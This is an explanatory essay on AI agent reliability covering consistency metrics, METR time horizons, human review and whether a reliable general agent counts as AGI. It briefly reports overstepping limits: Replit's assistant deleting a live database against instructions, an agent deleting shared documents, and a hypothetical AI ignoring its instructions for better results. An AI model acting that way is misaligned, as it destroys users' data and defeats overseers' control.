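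Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents. Nobody can list every request and website an agent will encounter, and it isn't always clear what counts as a failure, since an agent may get the right result in an unsafe way. They measure four properties instead, which recur in the safety standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

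| Dimension | What it covers | An example of poor reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same | An airline's agent approves a refund on three tries and refuses it on two |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with new wording, changed data formats and broken tools | It books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM" |
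| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success | Its warnings about bugs, given with 90% confidence, are right 55% of the time |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm results | It permanently deletes shared documents, where another agent only misnames a folder |

Each dimension has two or more measures. The one for consistent results is:

Outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

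Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. If an agent succeeds on four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the task scores 0.6², or 36%. Three successes out of five score only 4%. Five successes and five failures both score 100%, because the score measures consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

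Each agent attempted every task five times. It also received five paraphrases of the instructions, worked with tools that failed at random 20% of the time, and had to handle changes such as new date formats. After finishing a task, it rated its own confidence. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, though some components of reliability improved more. Recent models break fewer rules, and their confidence ratings are closer to their real success rates. But on GAIA, the ratings are no better than before at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models they are worse. Most models handle broken tools well, but many still do worse when somebody rewords the instructions.

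The overall score probably understates how much more useful agents have become. Safety improved, but the score leaves it out because Rabanser and colleagues don't want an average to hide rare disasters. The score also rewards agents for taking the same steps in the same order each time, which many customers wouldn't care about. The formula for outcome consistency can also penalise progress. An agent that goes from no successes in five runs to three is clearly more capable, but its score on that task drops from 100% to 4%. This may partly explain why small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency. Another reason, Rabanser and colleagues suggest, is that large models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

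The study shows that an employer can't assume an agent will behave consistently from day to day just because its accuracy is rising. It covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so other combinations of benchmark and harness could give different results.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention, although some people expect it to follow from capability. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of success every time, but say this makes little difference in practice. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

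An accuracy score below 100% doesn't show whether an agent keeps failing at the same tasks, which its developers could fix or avoid, or at different ones each day. An agent can also score well on a benchmark and then do much worse when small details of the task change.

Rabanser and colleagues are right about today's agents, but accuracy does limit how inconsistent an agent can be. An agent that averages 90% accuracy must score at least 64% on outcome consistency, and one that averages 99% must score at least 96%. Accuracy doesn't limit how much harm an agent can do when it fails. An agent could complete 99 out of 100 tasks and delete the customer database on the remaining one. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

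### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

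When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do two days of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR pays to do the tasks have never seen the project before and are more like new hires or freelancers.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks than before, as well as open-ended tasks on which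 models still do worse than people.

METR needed longer tasks because its old ones could no longer measure the best models precisely. Its January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). On 3 March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the January suite.

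### Why is the 80% horizon so much shorter?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often at longer tasks. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its 50% horizon, h, is then its half-life:

Chance of completing a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

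An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains how an agent can do an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is just the shorter one done twice.

Setting the chance of success to 0.8 and solving for t gives h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a larger gap, with measured 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The figures below for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum post that quotes METR's results.

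| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | Any | About a third as long | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

The most likely reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length can differ in how hard they are for an AI. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. Zhao notes the same pattern across METR's data, where an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

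For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon is about 90 minutes, but its 80% horizon is only 20 minutes, because it starts failing the hard tasks almost at once. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.22 instead of 0.32, even though the failure rate is constant within each task.

Even allowing for differences in task difficulty, a constant failure rate doesn't fully fit the data. If the rate were constant within each task, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row would be four times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon, however much tasks differed. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents repeat their successes more often than a constant failure rate predicts, which suggests that many tasks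 are either within an agent's abilities or beyond them.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to treat 80% horizons with caution. METR's tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, so a slight change in its success rate could move the horizon by many minutes. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, noticed that 50% horizons had begun to grow faster than 80% horizons, but some suspected that this was noise in the 50% estimates.

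### What about 99%?

Few employers would hire somebody who failed a fifth of their tasks, so the 99% horizon would be more informative than the 80% one. METR doesn't publish it, and measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the result. If the marking scheme had the wrong answer for 2% of the tasks, even a perfect agent would score 98%. This is a realistic worry, since nearly half of the original τ-bench airline tasks contained errors.

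Extrapolating from the 50% horizon doesn't work well either, because the answer depends on the shape of the curve. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier proposal after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

Horizon at success rate p = h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. The table uses k values of 1 and 0.6 for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

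| Success rate required | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

The one-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, but the two columns show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a task an agent can complete reliably. A third curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

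Zhao argues that the falling failure rate may not reflect how agents work. If tasks differ in difficulty, the long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be ones that suit it, so its failure rate will seem to fall with length even if it is constant or rising within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that no curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can rule out this explanation.

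Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that METR-style 80% horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on internal AI use and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from another index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

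### How reliable are people?

People fail at METR's tasks too. On a graph that Ord reproduces from the original paper, the success rate of professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average falls to about 50% for 90-minute tasks. An employer who demanded a 99% success rate from an agent on such tasks would be asking for far more than these professionals achieved.

People's success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, though. A constant failure rate would leave them with a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Hamilton's estimate of k for people is about 0.37. If a person and an agent with a k of 0.6 had the same 50% horizon, their success rates at other lengths would be:

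| Length of task | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the 50% horizon | 73% | 82% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 22% | 9% |

The agent would be the better choice for short tasks and the person for long ones. People may do better on long tasks because they are better at recovering from mistakes. Another possible reason is that the human figures combine people of different abilities. The strongest people complete most of the long tasks, so the group's success rate would fall more slowly as tasks get longer, even if each person had a constant failure rate.

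METR's human data is also a poor guide to how employees perform. Some participants failed because they gave up or ran out of time, and none knew the project. An employee who has worked on the same software for three years would do better, and could ask a colleague for help. But METR's human times come only from people who succeeded, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

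A fair comparison would measure an agent against people who already do the job, counting the errors that remain after they have checked their own work. Suppose a bookkeeper enters 1,000 invoices a month, gets five wrong and catches four of them when the accounts don't balance. An agent that also gets five wrong but catches none leaves five times as many errors, even though both entered 99.5% of the invoices correctly. An agent that leaves one error a month matches the bookkeeper, unless that error is much more serious, such as paying the same supplier 100 times.

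Copies of an agent can also make the same mistake. If one bookkeeper misunderstands a tax rule, the others in the office probably won't, but 1,000 companies using the same agent may all get the rule wrong on the same day. Rabanser and colleagues note that AI agents often share training data and tend to fail together. An agent that replaces a whole profession may therefore need to be more reliable than any one person in it.

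For some work, even a careful person's error rate is far too high. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No pilot could guarantee that alone, so airlines rely on backup systems, checklists and a second pilot. An agent in such a job would have to do as well as the person does within that system, but it would not have to meet the target by itself.

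### Checking and retrying

Checks can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. An agent that succeeds on 99% of its steps completes 37% of its 100-step tasks. If each task is divided into ten blocks of ten steps, the result of every block is checked, and the agent can repeat a failed block once, it will complete about 91% of its tasks, provided the checks never miss an error.

Retrying helps only when failures vary from one run to the next. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task with mixed results, it would also succeed on 50% of all the tasks at the first attempt, but retries could not raise that above 67%.

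The checks also have to be accurate. Suppose an agent does 80% of its tasks correctly, and a checker approves all the correct work and rejects 90% of the incorrect work. Of every 100 results, it approves 80 good ones and two bad ones, so about 98% of the approved work is correct, up from 80%. Retrying the rejected tasks won't raise the 98%, because the checker will approve the same share of bad results each time. If the checker is a copy of the agent's model, it may also miss the kinds of errors the agent makes.

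Nowaczyk (2025) argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that reliability depends mainly on the design of the system around the model. In his running example, an agent looks after the power systems of a fleet of electric vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, a language model suggests a cause and a remedy. Other components check that the suggestion fits known faults, test the remedy in a simulation, and allow only reversible actions, such as temporarily limiting the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the system does nothing and calls a person.

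This design works well for a fleet of vehicles because engineers know which actions are safe and can write rules for them. A general-purpose agent has to handle requests that its developers never thought of. The developers can still require approval for payments or keep backups of every file, but they can't write a test for whether an unfamiliar task has gone well. Because a general agent is harder to check than a narrow one, it needs to be more reliable by itself.

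### Human review

An agent can be useful despite frequent mistakes if a person reviews all its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why AI coding assistants spread so widely. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable when working without review. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suggests that an agent needs a higher success rate when its failures have serious consequences or its successes are hard to verify.

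The value of an assistant depends on how long the review takes. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and the person redoes any work that the agent gets wrong. The time they spend on each task is:

Human time = review time + (1 − success rate) × 60 minutes

| Success rate | Review time | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
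| 99% | None | Under 1 minute, plus the cost of undetected mistakes |

Even the 80% agent saves almost two-thirds of the person's time when its work is quick to review, but it saves no time when review is slow, such as rereading a long contract line by line. At 99%, the person spends nearly all the remaining time reviewing work that was already right.

To save that time as well, the employer has to stop reviewing everything, as managers do with employees they trust. The agent would then have to detect when a task was beyond its ability and ask for help. If its confidence reliably separated good work from bad, a person could review only the tasks where its confidence was low. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to make this distinction had not noticeably improved on GAIA, the more general of their two benchmarks.

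## Is a reliable general-purpose agent the same thing as AGI?

If AGI means an AI that can do people's work, a reliable general-purpose agent would be AGI, as long as that work includes learning new jobs. If AGI also has to learn as efficiently as a person or choose its own goals, the agent might not qualify. An AGI might also not be a reliable agent, because a system could have all of an adult's mental abilities and still be careless or never act.

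The argument for treating the two as the same has four premises:

1. The agent can attempt almost any cognitive task that people do.
2. It succeeds about as dependably as a competent adult.
3. It needs no more supervision than that adult.
4. Nothing else about being "human-level" matters in practice.

If all four premises are true, the agent is as capable as a person in every way that matters, so it is AGI. Premises 1 to 3 describe the agent, and engineers could in principle test them. Premise 4 is a claim about what AGI means, and it is the most controversial.

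### Hiring an AI as you would hire a person

The best-known version of the argument is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay by former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024). He predicted that chatbots would develop into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company and learns about it like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses their software and works independently for weeks to finish a big project. By AGI, he meant AI that could automate basically all remote jobs, including AI research. He complained that others had watered the term down to mean a really good chatbot.

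Aschenbrenner thought that the models of 2024 were already intelligent enough for much of this work but had three limitations. They had no background information about the company, like a smart new employee five minutes into the first day. They could reason coherently about a problem for only the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought. And they couldn't use a computer as a person does. If developers failed to fix these problems, he wrote, the world might be stuck with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

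The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed testing an AI on a job in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In his Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional, who has a computer with a web browser and video calls. The judge might train them to work in a call centre, for example, then have them take calls and give them feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional. Developers don't know the job in advance, so they can't tune their system to it as they can to a published benchmark.

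Passing the test for one job can't show that an AI is general, though, and Ng doesn't specify how many tests it has to pass. An AI that could do 80% of all jobs would have an 80% chance of passing one randomly chosen test, but only an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. The test also lasts only days, so it can show whether an AI picks up a job quickly but not whether it keeps improving for months.

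Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, proposes a test that needs no judge. In Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* (2025), he writes that AGI arrives "when it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously". He expects this to require five abilities:

- learning from experience without being prompted
- managing memory over long periods
- setting useful goals and pursuing them
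- contacting the user when it has news or needs help
- being safe and reliable enough to leave alone

A reader of Every objected that servers and fridges also run all the time. A narrow program that watches card payments for fraud is worth running day and night, but an AGI that was expensive to run might be worth switching off between jobs. Shipper's five abilities describe AGI better than his test does.

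In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital declared in its essay *2026* that "long-horizon agents are functionally AGI". Long-horizon agents are those that can keep working on a long task. The essay presents this as an investor's definition, not a technical one, and describes AGI as "the ability to figure things out". In its main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to lead the company's work with software developers, which takes the agent 31 minutes. The agent starts with job titles, finds that they don't show who is good at the work, and looks for popular conference speakers instead. It then checks their social media accounts, rules out two finalists who are unlikely to move, and drafts an email to the third.

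The example shows an agent changing its approach without being told to, which is part of general intelligence. But it ends with a drafted email, so we don't find out whether the candidate was interested or would be good at the job. Sequoia Capital concedes that agents still fail, and estimated that they could work reliably for about 30 minutes. Many of the agents it suggests "hiring" specialise in one profession, such as law or recruitment. The essay makes a reasonable case that agents had become useful enough to sell, but not that they had become as general or dependable as a person.

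| Version | Range of work | How dependable | How independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Basically every remote job | As good as the people who hold the jobs | Works alone for weeks |
| Ng | Any multi-day job that a judge designs | As good as a skilled professional | Gets training and feedback, like a new employee |
| Shipper | Not specified | Good enough for users to leave it running | Sets goals and works between instructions |
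| Sequoia Capital | Anything that takes some figuring out | Not specified | Works for hours and decides what to do next |

Aschenbrenner's version is the most demanding, since his drop-in worker would be well beyond an average adult.

### Does AGI have to be a reliable agent?

A system that answers any question as well as a suitable professional, but stops after each answer, is AGI only if general ability is enough without self-direction. The book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing when Legg suggested the name "AGI" required some self-direction. In a passage that Burnell and colleagues quote, it describes AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

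Even if general ability is enough for AGI, the system must have the abilities an agent needs. For example, someone could show it an office manager's emails every hour and ask what the manager should do next. If its advice is still good after three weeks, it lacks only tools and permission, and connecting it to the email program would produce a reliable agent. If its advice is no longer good by Wednesday because it has lost track of what it suggested on Monday, it has a weakness that few adults have, so it was never as capable as a person.

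But a system that can do a job may not do it dependably. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. A skilled accountant might still gamble with a client's money. An AI might be able to do any job but ignore its instructions whenever it expected a better result from doing something else. It would have the abilities of an AGI without being a reliable agent.

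### An agent that can't learn a new trade

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, points out that AI's abilities have turned out to be very uneven, so AI could meet one definition of AGI years before another. An agent that is excellent at existing work but bad at learning is therefore a realistic possibility. If AI improved evenly, it might meet every definition at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly matter.

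*AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a hypothetical agent of this kind. It works like OpenAI's o3, a model that can search the web and run code, but is much more competent. It can always find the right web page, however obscure, and it plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. However, it can't gain new skills from experience unless its developers retrain it. If one user helps it learn to work with a new piece of software, the next user has to give it the same help again. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would arguably count as AGI under many definitions but would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks.

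Suppose such an agent could do all of today's office work as dependably as people do. If new tasks replaced 5% of office work each year, the agent could do only about 60% of the work after ten years. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents regularly because their reliability may slip unnoticed as the world changes.

When first deployed, this agent would meet OpenAI's definition if "most economically valuable work" leaves out enough physical jobs. It wouldn't meet Chollet's definition, which is about learning new skills. Shipper criticises OpenAI's definition because the work it refers to keeps changing, but that work changes for people too, and they keep up by learning.

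### An agent that needs tidy work

An agent might be able to learn but be reliable only on clearly specified tasks. Suppose 70% of a job is clearly specified, such as reconciling two lists of payments, and 30% is not, such as working out why a customer is unhappy. An agent that succeeds on 99% of the first kind of work and half of the second succeeds on about 84% of the whole job. It would score 99% on a test that included only clearly specified tasks.

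This is a common reason for disagreement about whether AGI has arrived. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, said the latest models were "minimum viable AGI" because they could reason, plan, achieve goals and "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a human can do. But attempting most tasks only makes a system a general-purpose agent, not AGI. One commenter replied that the post's author used the models mainly for programming, and that they were much less competent in most other areas. Another thought the models would struggle in abstract fields where it is hard to tell whether you are doing well.

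### Is each weakness a failure of generality or reliability?

A defender of the four-premise argument can reply that neither agent is a counterexample. Learning a trade is a cognitive task, so an agent that can't do it isn't general enough. An agent that fails at messy work isn't reliable enough, because adults deal with messy work all the time.

Burnell and colleagues' work supports this reply. They suggest that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten mental faculties, which include learning, planning and awareness of one's own thinking, would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If so, a missing ability should eventually cause the system to fail at real work, and testers could find it without a separate theory of intelligence. This is still a hypothesis, and they recommend testing systems on both the faculties and real work.

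The reply works well for messy tasks, because anyone can include them in a test and an agent that fails at them will score lower. Learning, goals and knowing one's limits are more complicated.

### Learning over months

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that the biggest problem with language models was that they didn't improve with practice. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to do jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked. A model could learn some of his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

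He thinks written instructions don't solve this problem. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. Students can't learn to play just by reading the notes, however good the notes become.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the difference is one of degree. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what goes well or badly and adjusting, and that AI training could work in a similar way. AI systems were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each example, he said, but both were improving. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, from December 2025, Patel also predicted gradual progress and said AI would take perhaps another five to ten years to learn at a human level.

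A test of an agent's work can reveal a failure to learn, but only if the test lasts long enough. For example, a new human editor might produce publishable clips 50% of the time in the first month and improve by ten percentage points a month until reaching 95%, while an agent stays at 80%. The agent would have the higher average over six months (80% to 74%), but the person would have the higher average over a year (85% to 80%). A test that lasts a few days, like Ng's, would strongly favour the agent.

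Learning efficiency is harder to detect in this way. Greenblatt expects AI to make up for learning little from each example by practising a lot, and by learning a skill once and sharing it among many copies. If an agent needed 10,000 attempts to master a new accounting program but could complete them overnight in a simulation, its employer might never notice. Inefficient learning would matter more in a job with few chances to practise, such as negotiating with a particular supplier. If such jobs were rare, the agent could do nearly all of people's work and still not be AGI under Chollet's definition, which requires efficient learning. The two sides would then disagree about what AGI means rather than about how well the agent does its work.

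### Goals and limits

Shipper expects AGI to come up with useful goals of its own. If that means spotting work that needs doing, an agent that waited for instructions would fail premise 3, because it would need more supervision than a competent adult. If it means choosing what to care about, an agent could do every job perfectly without it. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* treats AGI as an agent that can pursue any goal, which doesn't require it to have chosen the goal. Majumdar similarly tests autonomy with goals from outside the system, and counts it against the system if clarifying them takes extra conversation.

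Pennachin and Goertzel's definition of AGI, which Toner quotes, also requires a system to control itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Someone who accepts that definition must reject premise 4, because no amount of good work would show that an agent had worries. The definition seems too demanding for most practical purposes, since an AI with no inner life could still deeply affect a company or a government.

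Not knowing one's limits is the clearest case of a hidden failure. According to Todd, AI in early 2026 was worse than almost everyone at judging how confident to be in a statement. Shipper's reader thought a truly intelligent agent should know when to ask for help, as a generalist knows when to call a specialist. An agent without this ability fails premise 3, even if its average success rate matches a competent adult's, because somebody has to check all its work.

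### When is the equivalence true by definition?

If defenders of the claim that a reliable general agent is AGI could call any weakness a failure of generality or reliability, no counterexample could refute it. Whenever a critic found something a reliable agent couldn't do, the defenders could add it to the list of tasks and say that the agent had never been general. The claim would then mean only that an AI with every ability AGI requires is AGI.

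Majumdar makes a similar point about the phrase "universal problem solver". No program can solve every problem, since some are mathematically unsolvable. But if you restrict the problems until a system can solve them all, it counts as universal only because of the restriction, so the label adds no information.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the tasks, the length of the test and the pass mark before looking at the system. If the tasks include learning an unfamiliar trade over six months, an agent that can't learn will fail, and it is fair to call that a failure of generality. If the tasks include only existing office work, the agent may pass, and evaluators can't add learning afterwards to explain why it still doesn't seem like AGI.

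The word "agent" can also make the argument circular. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that people should think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). If an agent must work like an employee, it isn't surprising that a reliable and general one would be AGI. "Levels of AGI" uses the word even more strictly, with "AI as an agent" meaning full autonomy. Lassiter and Bent note that this differs from the historical meaning, and that most AI agents aren't fully autonomous. The argument is more informative if an agent can be bad at its job, because reliability is then a separate requirement.

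### Tool or extra labour?

Todd draws a line at the human level because AI above it adds to the number of workers, whereas AI below it is a tool that makes workers more productive, as electricity and computers did. Todd notes that earlier technologies kept annual economic growth at a steady 2% or so, while AI that added to the workforce could make growth much faster. Such AI could also do scientific research, perhaps fitting a century of progress into ten years.

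A simple calculation shows why the last few tasks matter so much. If a job always needs some work from a person, and the AI's share takes no time at all, then:

Maximum increase in output per person = 1 ÷ the share of the work that still needs a person

If AI does half of the work, each person can produce at most twice as much. If it does 90%, the limit is ten times as much, and at 99% it is 100 times. The number of people stops limiting output only when the work needs no people at all. An economy in which AI did 99% of the work would already be very different from today's, so Todd's line is better understood as the end of a steep rise in output than as a sudden jump.

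Supervision counts as work that needs a person. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, describes "Some Simple Economics of AGI", a paper in which machines do most of the labour and people move into checking their agents' work. If people had to spend 5% of the original working time checking, output per person could rise at most twentyfold, however fast the agents worked. Premise 3 therefore matters as much to the economy as the agent's success rate.

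Todd ties the difference between tools and labour to generality, but it may depend more on how much supervision the AI needs. A driverless taxi is very narrow, yet it replaces the driver rather than making the driver more productive. Todd also accepts that an AI that was brilliant at scientific research but bad at most other jobs could transform society. Generality affects how much of the economy AI can take over, and whether people who lose one kind of work can find another.

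Aschenbrenner expected the move from tools to workers to be abrupt. He argued that companies need a long time to reorganise their work around a weaker AI system, but could give a drop-in worker an account and a manager and let it start. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of this in AI Snake Oil, because companies would still have to test agents carefully and fit them into their work. They add that society wouldn't let an AI run large experiments on people by itself, however good it became at medical research.

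An AI's abilities don't determine how fast companies adopt it, but a reliable general agent would remove some of the obstacles, since it could read a company's documents and ask employees questions. It would still need access to confidential files and somebody to take responsibility for its mistakes. New employees also need both, and companies routinely hire them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move to tasks that AI hasn't taken over, as they did after earlier inventions. This would work well if agents could do only the jobs their developers had trained them for. But if an agent could learn new jobs as quickly as people can, it would compete for those jobs too. It might learn them faster. As Patel points out, copies of an AI working in different jobs could combine what they had learned.

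## Where do narrower agents fit?

A narrow agent is low on generality, but it can be very reliable and need little supervision. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, can only drive, yet on city streets they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Narrowness helps because engineers can work out most of the conditions an agent will face, test it in them and keep it out of other conditions.

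| Agent | Generality | Reliability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Minimal: one game | Very high | Complete during a game |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Minimal: one chore | Moderate, but failures are cheap | High until it gets stuck |
| Waymo's car | Low: driving in chosen areas | High on city streets, unproven on freeways | High, with occasional help from people |
| Refund agent | Low: one company's refunds | Uneven | As much as the company allows |
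| Coding agent | Disputed | Higher when automatic tests can catch its mistakes | From suggesting a line of code to working alone for hours |

A narrow agent isn't necessarily reliable. A chess program and a refund agent each do one job, but the rules of chess define every position the program could encounter, while customers can describe a broken kettle in endless ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models do worse when somebody rewords the instructions, and a refund agent constantly receives requests in new wording.

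### How engineers limit a domain

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2020), a glossary entry from BSI, the British standards body, lists place, time of day, weather and type of road as possible conditions. For instance, a company might build a car only for dry city streets with low speed limits.

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 of the industry's automation scale, which means they can drive without supervision in certain conditions. A Level 5 car could do so in any conditions, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers.

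Engineers can list the kinds of situations a self-driving car must handle within its domain, but nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose office agent. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) describes tests that combine a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, with road and weather conditions, something to react to, such as a pedestrian, and possibly a fault, such as a broken sensor. If engineers list 10 manoeuvres, 50 sets of conditions, 40 objects or events and five equipment states, they get 100,000 combinations, which is too many for a test track but manageable in a simulator.

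The list is never quite complete for a car either. Rain ranges from drizzle to downpour, so it is hard to specify exactly where a domain ends. Thorn and colleagues think a car should be able to detect whether it is inside its domain. If it can't continue normally, it also needs a safe way out, such as pulling over or driving more slowly.

### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compared these miles with human driving in the same five areas and found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured somebody (about 180, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate) and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

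| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| **All five** | **0.67** | **3.77** | **82%** |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so a large reduction in one city may reflect worse human driving there rather than better driving by the cars. The reduction also varies by type of crash, and was 96% for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

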